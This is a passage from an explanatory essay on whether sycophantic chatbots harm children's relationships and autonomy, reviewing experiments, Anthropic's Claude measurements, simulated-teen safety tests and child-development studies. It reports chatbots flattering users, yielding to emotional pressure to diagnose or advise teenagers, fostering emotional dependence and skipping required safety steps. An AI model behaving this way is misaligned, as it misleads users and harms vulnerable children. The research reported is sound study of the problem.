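Overall, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points rather than a relative increase, which can't be calculated for the forum set because its posts were selected so that people's approval was zero. The researchers also counted only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up fewer than a third of a typical model's replies to the advice questions.

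The comparison with people is also limited because the human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, as Cheng and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint of the paper. A teenager who complains at lunch about a friend will probably hear something kinder than a columnist would say. Chatbots may flatter more than strangers do but not much more than a loyal best friend, though the friend knows the people involved and may have to see them the next day.

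The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of four quarrels whom Reddit users had blamed but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of that person's behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table compares those who received approval with those who received criticism.

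| | Imagined quarrel, varying the tone | Imagined quarrel, varying the supposed author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read critical AI replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. Yet people rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments on tone and on real conflicts, they trusted the approving AI's competence 6% to 8% more and its integrity 6% to 9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

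The AI's approval swayed participants' judgements just as much whether or not its tone was warm and humanlike. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply trusted their adviser more, but the approval swayed them to the same extent. The effect was stronger among those who thought their adviser was objective, which broadly fits the story of Hegel's lord.

The participants were English speakers in the United States with an average age of 38, and the paper reports no results for children. Older articles give different figures because the preprint covered only two experiments with 1,604 people and reported a 50% difference between models and humans.

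The experiments also had no control group that consulted no one. Participants received either approval or criticism, with no neutral option because people tended to read neutrality as approval. The experiments therefore show that an adviser's verdict influences people, but not whether consulting a flattering chatbot leaves someone less willing to apologise than consulting no one would. The effects were also weakest for real conflicts, which are closest to what users would bring to a chatbot.

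### Newer models and ordinary conversations

Some of these models are now several generations old, and companies have worked on the problem since. Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which users had asked Claude what to do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them. The share was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

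The 9% is compatible with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found on the Reddit posts, because Anthropic looked at requests for advice of every kind, including many about health and money, while Cheng's team selected cases in which the user was at fault. The figure for relationships is more relevant to a fifteen-year-old who has fallen out with a friend. Users also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects. Across all subjects, the rate of sycophancy was 18% when users argued and 9% when they didn't.

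Anthropic used these patterns to build training examples, and the rate for relationship advice in Opus 4.7 was half that of the model before it. The company says it can't tell how much of the drop came from the new examples, since much else changed between the two models. It also did the measuring itself, using one version of Claude to grade others. In a later report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6, but with a reservation about "wet blanket" responses, which apparently spoil the user's fun.

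People use the word "sycophantic" for several different things. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read and rate conversations with chatbots. Their eight final questions fall into three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view and never questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation).

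Excitement, obsequiousness and uncritical agreement are related, but a chatbot can score high on one and lower on another. Raters liked excited chatbots, disliked obsequious ones and had mixed opinions of uncritically agreeable ones. A teenager may therefore be put off by a chatbot that grovels but not by one that calmly agrees with everything, which is a concern if adults rely on children to notice the problem. Chatbots that scored higher for sycophancy also tended to seem more empathetic, and Rehani and colleagues suspect that the warmth people want from AI may contribute to its sycophancy.

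### When flattering advice still helps

Biased advice can contain useful information. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money with a stranger, choosing investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

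The ordinary chatbot slanted its advice. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the participant's leaning than one that didn't. But this didn't harden people's views. Those who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together than people who had decided alone, by 0.22 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the outcome, 82% had expected them to end up further apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it didn't drive them apart.

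Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people considered the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. When they sent the opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, they saw no sign that newer models flatter more. These findings weaken the idea that competition for users must make chatbots more and more agreeable, though people may already be getting about as much agreement as they want.

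Conlon and Schwardmann's results can be reconciled with those of Cheng's team. Someone choosing an investment may learn a fact that changes her mind, even from an adviser who mostly tells her what she wants to hear. Someone in a quarrel most often lacks the other person's view of it, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that view. The comparison groups also differ, since Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice from AI with no advice, while Cheng's team compared approval with criticism.

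Their explanation is less reassuring for children. They suggest that people expect a chatbot to flatter them, so they discount the flattery. Consistent with this, the chatbot brought regular users together more than it did people who used AI less than once a week. A nine-year-old might take the praise at face value, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Tests with simulated children

Researchers are reluctant to expose real children to chatbots that may behave badly, so they have a language model play the child. The largest of these tests is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 106 situations involving teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a simulated teenager discussed them with 18 chatbots, including models from late 2026 such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Another language model judged the 32,555 conversations by 22 safety criteria.

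The design is a good test of whether a chatbot holds its position. When a chatbot set a limit, such as declining to diagnose the teenager, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. The teenager accepted the limit in one copy and used emotional pressure to keep asking in another. Everything before that point was identical, so apart from chance, the teenager's persistence explains any difference between the copies. The table shows how much persistence raised the failure rate, in percentage points.

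| What the chatbot did wrong | Without extra instructions | When told the user was a teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Helped with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Diagnosed a mental health condition | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Gave advice on medication | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Diagnosed a medical condition | 7.3 | 4.5 |

Emotional pressure is no reason to think a diagnosis is safer, so a chatbot that gives in to it hasn't really objected. Still, a 12-point increase means the pressure made no difference in most of these comparisons.

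The chatbots also deferred to teenagers who turned down help from other people. Without extra instructions, such refusals raised failures to deal with emotional dependence by 17.6 points. Where possible, Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that some models write out before they reply. In 6% of cases, the model identified a risk but decided to skip or postpone a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had refused it. One wrote that it wouldn't bring up counselling straight away "since user already declined it". A caring relative might also wait before raising the subject again, so not every such delay is a fault, but the automatic judge marked 68% of these replies as failures.

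Overall, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the criteria that applied, and 24.9% when their instructions gave the user's age and told them to put safety first. These rates are high partly because a single failure in any version of a situation counted against the chatbot. Without the instructions, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62%, so results for the product a child uses would tell a parent more than results for AI in general.

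Tests of actual apps had similar results. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 popular apps on their default settings, using simulated children aged 10 to 17. Of the 1,144 conversations, 47% failed. When a lonely ten-year-old said that nobody understood her, one app answered, "I'd choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever." Another went along when a teenager skipped sports practice to keep chatting, though most friends would have asked about the practice.

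KORA found that resistance to flattery predicted an app's safety better than any other behaviour it looked at. The association is loose because it rests on only 11 apps, and it may arise because careful companies do well on both. Apps made for schools did better than companion apps and general assistants.

In KORA's earlier test of 32 models, described in Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety*, scores rose by an average of 26 points when testers told a model it was talking to a child, but scores for psychological and emotional safety rose by only 14. Models scored only 27% on handling children's one-sided attachment to a chatbot. They seem fairly good at steering a conversation away from knives, but less good at responding to a child who says the chatbot is her only friend.

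*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) reports that child-safe behaviour depends on telling the model explicitly that the user is a child, and that this behaviour can get worse as a simulated child keeps asking follow-up questions. Small children often ask follow-up questions, so telling the model once may not be enough.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to real children. A simulated child in *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) writes "shud" for "should" and leaves out full stops, but a child's spelling is easier to imitate than what she wants or how long she stays upset. Clinicians rated Mock's simulated teenagers mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked them. The conversations were also short, with at most 20 exchanges in Mock's test. Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends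 to get worse the longer people interact with a model, so brief tests may understate how sycophantic chatbots are after months of use.

Simulating what agreement does to a child is harder still. In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated a class of 20 pupils who could take their worries to a friend or to a chatbot. In all ten versions of the class, pupils ended up less self-reliant with an affirming chatbot than with no chatbot. But the program's design partly produced this result. Its rules made a pupil more self-reliant whenever she confided in a friend or kept a worry to herself, while another language model determined how talking to the chatbot affected her. Tamai and Dan state that the result doesn't measure effects on people.

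These tests cover chatbots and apps that children mostly type to. They don't cover talking toys, so they provide little evidence about the four-year-old whose toy lets her change the rules of a game.

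## Whether habits formed with AI reach children's dealings with people

A chatbot that never objects might do a child little harm if she behaves differently with people than with the chatbot and sees them as much as before. The last premise of the argument is that her habits with the chatbot will carry over to people (carryover) or her time with it will replace time with them (displacement). Either can happen without the other. A girl might start ordering her brother around while seeing him just as much, or she might stay polite to him but see him less.

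Parents have worried about carryover since smart speakers became popular. In a 2016 Medium post, one parent wrote that Alexa tolerated poor manners and was in effect encouraging a four-year-old to boss it around. In a 2026 opinion piece in Stuff, a professor of language teaching writes that children who give machines short, direct instructions may not become ruder, but may come to expect every conversation to deliver quick results. Neither writer offers data. BYU's *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (2019) describes a study of 274 adults that found little reason to think digital assistants were making them ruder to other people. This finding may not apply to young children, who are still learning manners that most adults learned long before they owned a smart speaker.

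### A word that makes machines speed up

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether children carry over a habit from an AI to people by teaching them a made-up word. In the experiment, 22 children aged 5 to 10 chatted with a tablet character that a hidden researcher controlled. The character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to remind it to speed up. Fourteen children used the word the first time the character slowed down, and the others did so after one to three reminders.

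Each child then talked with a second character, a parent and an unfamiliar researcher. All three slowed down in the same way, and none mentioned the word. The parents tried again at home and reported what happened.

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 |
| Unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 |

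More than half of the children therefore used a command for machines on a parent, but most of them seem to have been playing. They had said the word matter-of-factly to the characters, while 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent in the laboratory did so playfully and affectionately. One girl grinned and told her mother, "You're not a robot, mama!" before trying it. Several parents described the word as an inside joke. The joke works only if the child knows that the word is meant for machines, so these children were not confusing their parents with machines.

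The experiment also invited play, because the mother imitated the tablet's drawl and then, as instructed, sped up on command just as the tablet had. A brother at home has no such instructions. If his sister orders him to fetch her shoes, he can refuse, and her habit of giving orders may not last long.

With the unfamiliar researcher, most children waited patiently through very slow questions and then answered them. Only two of the children who had just used the word on a parent used it again with the researcher. Hiniker and colleagues conclude that children are selective about where they use what they learn from machines. This is only partly reassuring, because the children used the word most with the people they felt freest with, and the experiment didn't include siblings or close friends, who also belong to that group.

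Hiniker told the University of Washington (2021) that the team was curious about habits a child "might incidentally acquire" by chatting with a device. But the character taught this word directly and gave reminders until the child had learned it. No group learned the word from a person or a cartoon, so the study can't show whether children copy machines more readily than they copy either of those.

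### Machines that insist on "please"

If rudeness can spread from machines to people, politeness might spread too. *If You Ask Nicely* (Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2018) tested a voice assistant called Eliza on 20 adults. With some of them, Eliza refused any request that wasn't polite, and these participants said "please" significantly more often. Many of them later criticised Eliza's attitude and said it had no right to expect politeness. *Excuse Me, Robot* (2020) suggests that they probably said "please" just to avoid the annoyance of another rebuke.

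Their reaction resembles van der Rijt and colleagues' complaint about chatbots that demand what nobody owes them. It also shows that people can change how they speak to a machine without accepting that it deserves respect. But the experiment measured only how people spoke to Eliza, so it gives no evidence on whether this carries over to how they speak to other people.

Mandagere (2020) tested a voice assistant that praised children for speaking politely. Parents in five families reported that their children, aged 5 to 13, spoke more politely than before. But the study had no comparison group, and parents who know that researchers are interested in manners may prompt their children more often or notice "please" more. Politeness words are easy to count, which may be why researchers chose them. Taking turns and noticing that a friend is upset matter more to a friendship, but children learn these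 skills slowly, so a short study is unlikely to detect a change.

### Slaveholders' children and violent video games

Because there is so little direct evidence, people often argue by analogy. Thomas Jefferson, who owned slaves himself, wrote that the children of slaveholders were "nursed, educated, and daily exercised in tyranny". *We Must Steward, Not Subjugate Nor Worship AI*, an essay in The New Atlantis, applies this remark to lifelike AI. The essay accepts that a robot tool is nothing like a human slave, but argues that commanding something that seems to be a person harms the owner's character in either case. It quotes the theologian and computer scientist Jordan Wales, who fears that people who treat humanlike bodies as commodities will be "trained to be slaveholders".

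The comparison with slaveholders' children doesn't fit a smart speaker well. Those children tyrannised people, so the habit didn't have to spread from things to people. The adults around them and the law also treated this as normal. A child who hears her father bark at a speaker will usually hear him speak differently to her mother a moment later. Wales's version of the comparison depends on a humanlike body, so it applies better to a future household android than to Alexa or a chatbot on a phone.

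The history of slavery can also support the opposite conclusion, that habits formed with AI don't carry over to people. If Allen Wood is right that slave owners could still treat one another as equals, even a habit of cruelty towards one group of people need not extend to others when society separates them, and a habit of ordering machines around might stay with machines. Jefferson's remark is more useful as an account of how children learn. He thought they learned tyranny by watching their elders as well as by practising it, which suggests that how parents talk to a smart speaker in front of a child could matter as much as how the child talks to it.

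Violent video games are closer to ordinary childhood, and Kahn and colleagues relied on research about them as it stood in 2006. By 2020, the American Psychological Association had reported a small but reliable link between violent games and aggressive behaviour such as yelling and pushing, but too little evidence to conclude that the games cause violence. Some psychologists think that even the claim of a link to aggression goes too far.

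Violent video games and smart speakers both let a child practise on something she can't hurt. But pressing a button to shoot a monster is physically nothing like hitting a classmate, whereas a girl might say "play it again" to her brother in the same kitchen and the same tone she uses with the speaker. That could make habits carry over more easily from a speaker. The carryover might also be harder to spot, since a teacher who sees a child hit someone will step in, but may not notice that a child has become a little more demanding. After decades of research on thousands of players, psychologists still disagree about whether violent games make people more aggressive, and any effect is small. A study that tested 22 children with a nonsense word can't rule out an effect of that size for AI.

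### Misunderstandings that children let pass

Children may carry over habits from talking with AI, and they may also miss practice they would have had with a person. The clearest evidence of missed practice concerns misunderstandings. When a conversation partner mishears a child, she can repeat what she said, correct the mistake or ask what the partner meant. Researchers call this conversational repair.

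In *I Said Knight, Not Night!*, Li, Thomas and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 71 children aged 4 to 8 to make up stories with either an experimenter or a smart speaker running GPT-4. They then searched the recordings for breakdowns, moments when something interrupted the flow of conversation, and noted what the child did next.

| | With AI | With a person |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns | 105 | 74 |
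| Attempts at repair | 45 | 58 |
| – child repeated what she had said | 4 | 30 |
| – child corrected the partner | 8 | 14 |
| – child asked what the partner meant | 24 | 14 |
| – child went along with the mistake | 9 | 0 |

Li and colleagues generously count going along with a mistake as a kind of repair. In one exchange, a child said "perhaps", the AI heard "a hat" and asked what colour it was, and the child smiled awkwardly and answered "yellow". Excluding such cases, children tried to repair about a third of communication breakdowns with the AI, compared with more than three-quarters of those with a person. Children went along with mistakes fairly rarely, though, and much more often made no attempt at repair.

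The experimenter sat next to the child, while the AI was only a speaker, so some of the difference may come from having somebody in the room. Gampe and Zahner-Ritter (2021), in *Differences between human- and robot-directed speech and communication?*, avoided this problem by having 50 five-year-olds play a treasure-hunt game remotely with a partner called Sila. They told half of the children that Sila was a person and the other half that it was a voice assistant. Preliminary results from half of the sample showed that children did less to establish a shared understanding with the assistant. When Sila misunderstood them, children who thought it was a machine also tended to say less. In 2023, Gampe and colleagues reported that after staged errors, children were less likely to keep engaging with a voice assistant than with a person.

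Letting a machine's mistakes pass may be sensible. Two-thirds of the breakdowns with AI in Li's study came from unclear or misheard speech, and a child who has used Siri may know that saying "knight" again won't help. She also has no friendship with the machine to protect. Better speech recognition won't restore the practice of repairing misunderstandings, because a child has nothing to repair if the machine always recognizes her words correctly. Neither study tested whether children became worse at repair with people afterwards.

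In Li's study, children who more readily believed that animals, machines and trees have minds attempted more repairs, with no clear difference in this pattern between the two kinds of partner. So a child who thinks an AI has a mind may get more practice from talking to it than one who sees it as a gadget. This complicates the usual advice to keep reminding children that they are talking to a machine, since the reminder might protect them from one problem but make the conversation less useful.

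Children also distinguish between people and machines in other ways. In 2021, Xu and colleagues found that three- to six-year-olds gave longer and more frequent answers to an experimenter who read them a story than to a smart speaker, but spoke more clearly to the device. Aeschlimann and colleagues (2020) found that children were more willing to share information with a person and to offer help. Research reviewed by Hiniker and colleagues found that even two-year-olds explain themselves differently to a parent than to an unfamiliar adult.

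This evidence counts against carryover. A child who adjusts so readily to whoever or whatever she is talking to is unlikely to address her grandmother as she would a smart speaker. But the evidence also makes displacement more of a concern, because if children put less effort into conversations with AI, those conversations are a poor replacement for time with people.

### Time and trust taken from people

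How much time with people a child loses by talking to a chatbot depends on what she would otherwise have been doing. Suppose a girl talks to a chatbot for an hour a day. If she would have spent 50 of those minutes watching television, she loses at most ten minutes with people, but if she would have spent them with her sister, she loses most of the hour. Surveys of how many children use chatbots, or how often, don't measure what that use replaces.

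Even asking a chatbot for homework help can replace a conversation with a person. A boy who asks it about fractions might otherwise have asked his father, and the two might have argued about the method. A child may also begin to confide in a chatbot instead of her family while spending as much time with them as before. A teenager may eat dinner with her family every evening and tell only the chatbot that she has fallen out with her best friend.

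Few studies follow children long enough to measure whether habits formed with AI change how they deal with people. Surveys taken at a single moment, like the Jed Foundation's, can't replace such studies. The remaining evidence is a handful of small studies of what happens when AI joins families and playmates.

*Young Children's Creative Storytelling with ChatGPT vs. Parent* (2024) compared how eight children aged 5 and 6 made up stories with ChatGPT and with a parent. ChatGPT gave positive feedback more often than the parents did, and more of the children chose it as their favourite partner. This is weak evidence, because the sample was small and the children may have liked ChatGPT for its novelty, but a preference like this could well be how AI begins to displace children's dealings with people.

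Pantoja and colleagues (2019) came closer to observing displacement itself. They gave three- and four-year-olds talking toy animals. At first, a researcher secretly typed the animals' lines and could have them make a suggestion whenever the children drifted apart, which brought the children back to playing together. When the researchers then let the children choose the lines on a tablet, the children made the animals talk almost twice a minute and spent less time playing with each other.

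Other designs have increased talk within families. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary* describes an AI that offered discussion prompts to involve parents, which supported children's language and led to richer family conversations. Rosita, a character in a bilingual e-book for children aged 3 to 6, asks parents and children to connect the story with their own lives. Rosita's designers found that these questions started conversations about the day's events and shared memories. However, researchers built Rosita for this purpose, and a company that presents its app as a child's private friend has less reason to encourage the child to talk with her parents.

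Smart speakers at home have had mixed effects. Beneteau and colleagues (2020) found that family members had minor conflicts over Alexa, interrupting one another's requests and disagreeing about the music. Parents also used Alexa's timers to end activities, and children seemed to accept this more readily from the device than from a parent, probably because a machine seemed impartial. This makes evenings quieter, but a child can't exchange reasons with a timer the way she has to with her father when they argue about bedtime.

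### What a decisive study would need

To settle the question, researchers would have to randomly assign families to groups and follow them for a school year or longer. One group of children could use an AI that gives way whenever they insist, another could use the same AI told to hold its position until they offer a reason, and a third would use neither. Comparing the first two groups would show whether push-back matters, and comparing them with the third would show the effect of having any such AI.

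The most important measurements would involve other people. Before and after the year, observers who don't know which AI a child has used could watch her settle a dispute with a sibling or classmate, so that the study doesn't rely on parents' impressions. To measure displacement, families could keep diaries of how the child spends her time and with whom, and researchers could ask her whom she told about her last serious problem.

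Such a study would have to be large. A true difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups would be small but could matter across millions of children. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 390 children in each group. They would need still more to look separately at children with few friends, who would be harmed most if the argument is right.

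An ethics committee might well refuse to let researchers give lonely nine-year-olds a flattering AI companion app for a year. It would probably be more willing to approve a trial with children who already use such an app, in which a randomly chosen half receive a version that disagrees with them more. This could show whether disagreement from AI improves how these children deal with people, but not what the app had displaced before the trial began.

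## Autonomy as judging and deciding for oneself

Autonomy is harder to observe than how often a girl compromises with her brother, because two children can do the same thing when only one of them has decided it for herself. Children can judge for themselves in some matters before others. A six-year-old may know why she prefers one friend to another but not why she should wear a coat.

Suppose Nora, a ten-year-old, comes home from a bad violin lesson and tells a chatbot she wants to give up. The chatbot replies that she knows herself best and that stopping takes courage. It drafts a message to her teacher and offers to look for classes in drums, judo or pottery. Nora sends the message and feels much better.

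Nora got her way and acted independently, since no adult told her what to do, and she had more options than most ten-year-olds. But she never asked herself whether she dislikes the violin or only disliked that lesson, and a month later she may not be able to say why she stopped. If she had talked it over with her father for a week and then quit the violin, she would have had to wait and would have been less independent, but the decision would have been more her own.

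A person can need help and still be autonomous. In *Designing for children's autonomy and agency in the age of artificial intelligence*, Zhao describes autonomy as acting in line with one's own beliefs, values and motivations, and agency as the ability to make meaningful choices. Zhao also says that people often exercise agency through others. They may rely on someone with more expertise or power to act for them, as when a mother phones her child's teacher. They may also rely on someone who supports their own ability to act, as when a father helps his daughter think.

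### Open futures and willing children

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that children have some rights they can't use yet, such as the right to choose a religion or a career. Adults hold these rights in trust, and can violate them years before the children can use them. If a girl's education prepares her for only one way of life, she may have few options left by the time she is old enough to choose. In one of Feinberg's cases, the state prosecuted Amish parents for keeping their children out of school from about the age of 14. The parents belonged to a Christian community that lives largely by farming, and they argued that their religion required them to keep their children out of school.

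Taken literally, such a right would forbid almost everything, because a child can't spend the same hour on both violin and judo. The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no parent can keep every future open, and that a child who samples everything misses what only years of commitment can give. Nora's chatbot offers this kind of sampling when it suggests drums, judo and pottery. It seems better to read Feinberg as protecting a child's later ability to choose well, which requires some real alternatives and some practice in weighing them. By that standard, giving up one instrument matters little, but a habit of dropping activities before thinking about them could matter a good deal.

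Feinberg also asked how autonomous adults can be said to have made themselves who they are, when parents and teachers shaped the child who began the work. He answered that self-making has no starting point. Good parents respond to inclinations the child already shows, and her own share in the process grows as she does. A chatbot that adapts to a child can closely resemble such a parent. But Nora's father has watched her for ten years and can ask what she might want at twenty, while the chatbot may have only her mood after one lesson to go on.

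Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who founded self-determination theory, treat autonomy as a basic psychological need, alongside the needs to feel competent and to feel close to others. They hold that people act autonomously when they endorse what they do, even if somebody else suggested it. Motives can be more or less autonomous. From least to most autonomous, a child might practise an instrument because her father pays her, because she would feel guilty otherwise, because she wants to join an orchestra, or because she loves playing.

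On this view, a firm limit needn't weaken autonomy. In 1984, Koestner, Ryan and colleagues let 44 American first- and second-graders paint, and asked some to keep the paints tidy. Some children were given the rules as orders, while others heard much the same rules from an adult who admitted that slopping paint around can be fun. The children given orders were less interested in painting afterwards and made less creative pictures, but the sympathetic version did little or no harm compared with having no rules. A partner may therefore be able to refuse a child something without weakening her autonomy, depending on how it refuses.

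Self-determination theory is less helpful in Nora's case, because researchers usually measure autonomy by asking people whether they feel willing. Nora felt entirely willing, so her conversation with the chatbot would probably score as very supportive of autonomy on a questionnaire, even though she examined no reasons. Evidence that children feel free when they talk to AI would therefore do little to show whether they are judging for themselves.

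### An AI that follows and an AI that leads

Nora's chatbot praised what she was already inclined to do, so nothing tested her judgement. Suppose she asks a different chatbot whether she should give up, and it tells her that she'd regret it and sets out a practice plan, which she adopts without further thought. That chatbot has replaced her judgement. She may be just as content, and her parents would probably be happier, but she still hasn't decided for herself.

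Reducing one of these threats can increase the other. If developers make a chatbot state its views more firmly so that it defers to children less, they risk more leading, and if they make it hold back its views, they risk more following. Both can also occur in one conversation, as when a chatbot confidently tells a girl why a classmate ignored her, then agrees with whatever she proposes to do about it. Even agreement alone can lead a little, because it gives a child's opinion the support of an adviser that seems neutral. Cheng and colleagues found this in adults, who became surer they were right when an AI approved of them.

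The argument about push-back concerns AI that follows the child's lead. Evidence that children defer to machines is a separate reason to worry about autonomy. It doesn't support the claim that AI seldom objects, and if anything it describes a child in the position Piaget worried about, who obeys an authority instead of working things out.

Brookings' *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* describes a very simple case of AI leading a child. Two children, aged 5 and 6, were playing with a talking stuffed toy when its battery ran low. The toy told them to find a charger, and the five-year-old began searching the house without fetching an adult. He was acting independently of his parents, but only because the toy had told him to. Older children ask for guidance outright. Internet Matters found that 23% of British children who had used a chatbot had sought advice from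 one.

### Three robots and a line

Children sometimes go along with machines even about things they can see for themselves. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many people repeated it at least some of the time. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, replaced the actors with three small humanoid robots. Adults conformed to a group of people but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine did conform to the robots. Those who judged the lines alone were right 87% of the time, compared with 75% when the robots were present.

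Digital Trends reports that 74% of the 43 children gave the same wrong answer as the robots. This appears to misread the figure, which is the percentage of the children's wrong answers that matched the robots'. The children repeated the robots' mistake in fewer than one in five answers. The article also concludes that children treat pressure from robots like pressure from their peers, but the researchers would have needed to test children with a group of other children as well to show that.

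A child who names the wrong line may still believe her eyes but not want to be the odd one out. Her judgement is then intact, but she is unwilling to act on it. It is hard to say whether a chatbot would have more or less influence than the robots. It might have less because it is one voice instead of three, and a child alone with it has no group to fit in with. But it might have more because it can give persuasive reasons for nearly anything, while the robots gave none. Children could also check the length of the lines by looking, which they can't do with most of the things they ask chatbots about.

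### Asking a parent or ChatGPT

An experiment in Sweden let 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds choose whether their own parent or ChatGPT should answer questions. Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and two colleagues published it in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026, and SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes it in detail. Each child had a phone connected to a parent in a nearby room and a tablet running ChatGPT's voice mode. After about five minutes of free conversation with ChatGPT and a short demonstration, the child heard 21 questions and chose who should answer each one. Neither the parent nor ChatGPT could hear when the child chose the other, so the children didn't have to worry about hurting anyone's feelings.

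Scores ran from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to +7, for a child who always chose the AI.

| Kind of question | Example | Average at age 6 | Average at age 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How far away is the moon? | 2.23 | 2.09 |
| Other people | What does it mean if someone looks at you a lot but says nothing? | 2.74 | 2.83 |
| The child's own life | What was your first word? | −2.60 | −4.26 |

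The children put about five of the seven questions about other people to ChatGPT and about two to their parent, assuming each question was scored as one point for or against the AI. They didn't favour ChatGPT significantly more for these questions than for questions about facts. The researchers had expected children to prefer AI for facts and parents for questions about the child's own life, but had made no prediction for questions about other people.

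Much of this looks like good judgement. ChatGPT probably does know more about the moon than most parents, and one child explained that the AI "knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me". Of the 35 eight-year-olds, 94% said that the AI could make mistakes, though only one thought their parent knew more than it did.

The questions about other people are more troubling. Why somebody keeps staring depends on who it is and what happened at break time, and a parent may know both. ChatGPT couldn't find out because it had instructions not to ask follow-up questions. Astor's team also suggests that children who regularly consult AI about feelings and motives may adopt its vocabulary for them. A boy who often hears that his classmates are "setting boundaries" might begin to sort people's behaviour that way without anybody telling him what to do. This would be a subtler kind of leading,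 but the experiment didn't test for it.

The children never said why they chose as they did. They had spent more time warming up with the AI than with their parent, and a talking tablet may have been more fun. An earlier experiment makes novelty a serious possibility. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) asked 30 five- and six-year-olds whether they wanted to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or from a person. The children preferred the Echo but didn't trust it more than they trusted the person.

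In other studies, too, children readily turn to machines for facts. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment in which three- to six-year-olds watched a robot and a person name familiar objects, then offer names for new ones. The children tended to favour the robot. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), the psychologists Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman write that by the age of seven, children often prefer technology to teachers, other adults or peers for science facts and current events. Children also prefer it for predictions about the future, where a device has no obvious advantage.

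Findings about social matters are less consistent. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi had children choose between a robot that could think and one that could feel. Older children trusted the thinking robot more on facts, but in a social task children chose the two robots equally often. The experiment offered only robots, so it can't show whether the children would rather have asked their mothers.

Children can rely on a good source and still be autonomous. Adults sensibly rely on atlases and doctors as long as they can say roughly why they trust them and would stop after enough mistakes. In these experiments, children chose whom to ask or whose answer to accept, usually in a single session and with nothing at stake. To learn about lasting autonomy, researchers would have to look at what the same children do later without the AI. They could test whether a child can defend a decision, changes her mind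 when she hears a good reason, and rejects bad advice from a source she normally trusts. Deference at six or seven predicts little by itself, since most small children defer to their parents about nearly everything and a great many grow up to disagree with them about politics and religion. They may not develop the same habit of disagreeing with AI.

### Knowing what to be wary of

To judge what she reads or hears, a child may need to know where it came from. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested whether 37 American children aged 6 to 10 could tell. The children met two characters, a teacher called Ms. Shelby and an AI called SmartBot, then guessed which had produced each of 128 short texts and pictures. They knew that exactly half came from each.

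| | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Adults, everything | 59% |
| Children, everything | 49% |
| Children, pictures of objects | 54% |
| Children, art | 51% |
| Children, texts | 47% |
| Children, faces | 43% |

The children performed at about chance level, and the adults did only somewhat better. With faces, the children did worse than chance because they tended to take artificial ones for real. The researchers used one-sided tests, choosing the direction after they had seen that the average was below chance. With the more usual two-sided test, the result for faces is still significant, but the result for texts narrowly misses significance.

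Children who used more technology at home guessed worse (a correlation of −0.52). The measure of technology use also counted televisions and game consoles, and every parent said their child had never used generative AI, so AI use is unlikely to explain the result. Langer and colleagues suggest that heavy technology users may know newer, more polished AI and so mistake the flawed output of older models for human work.

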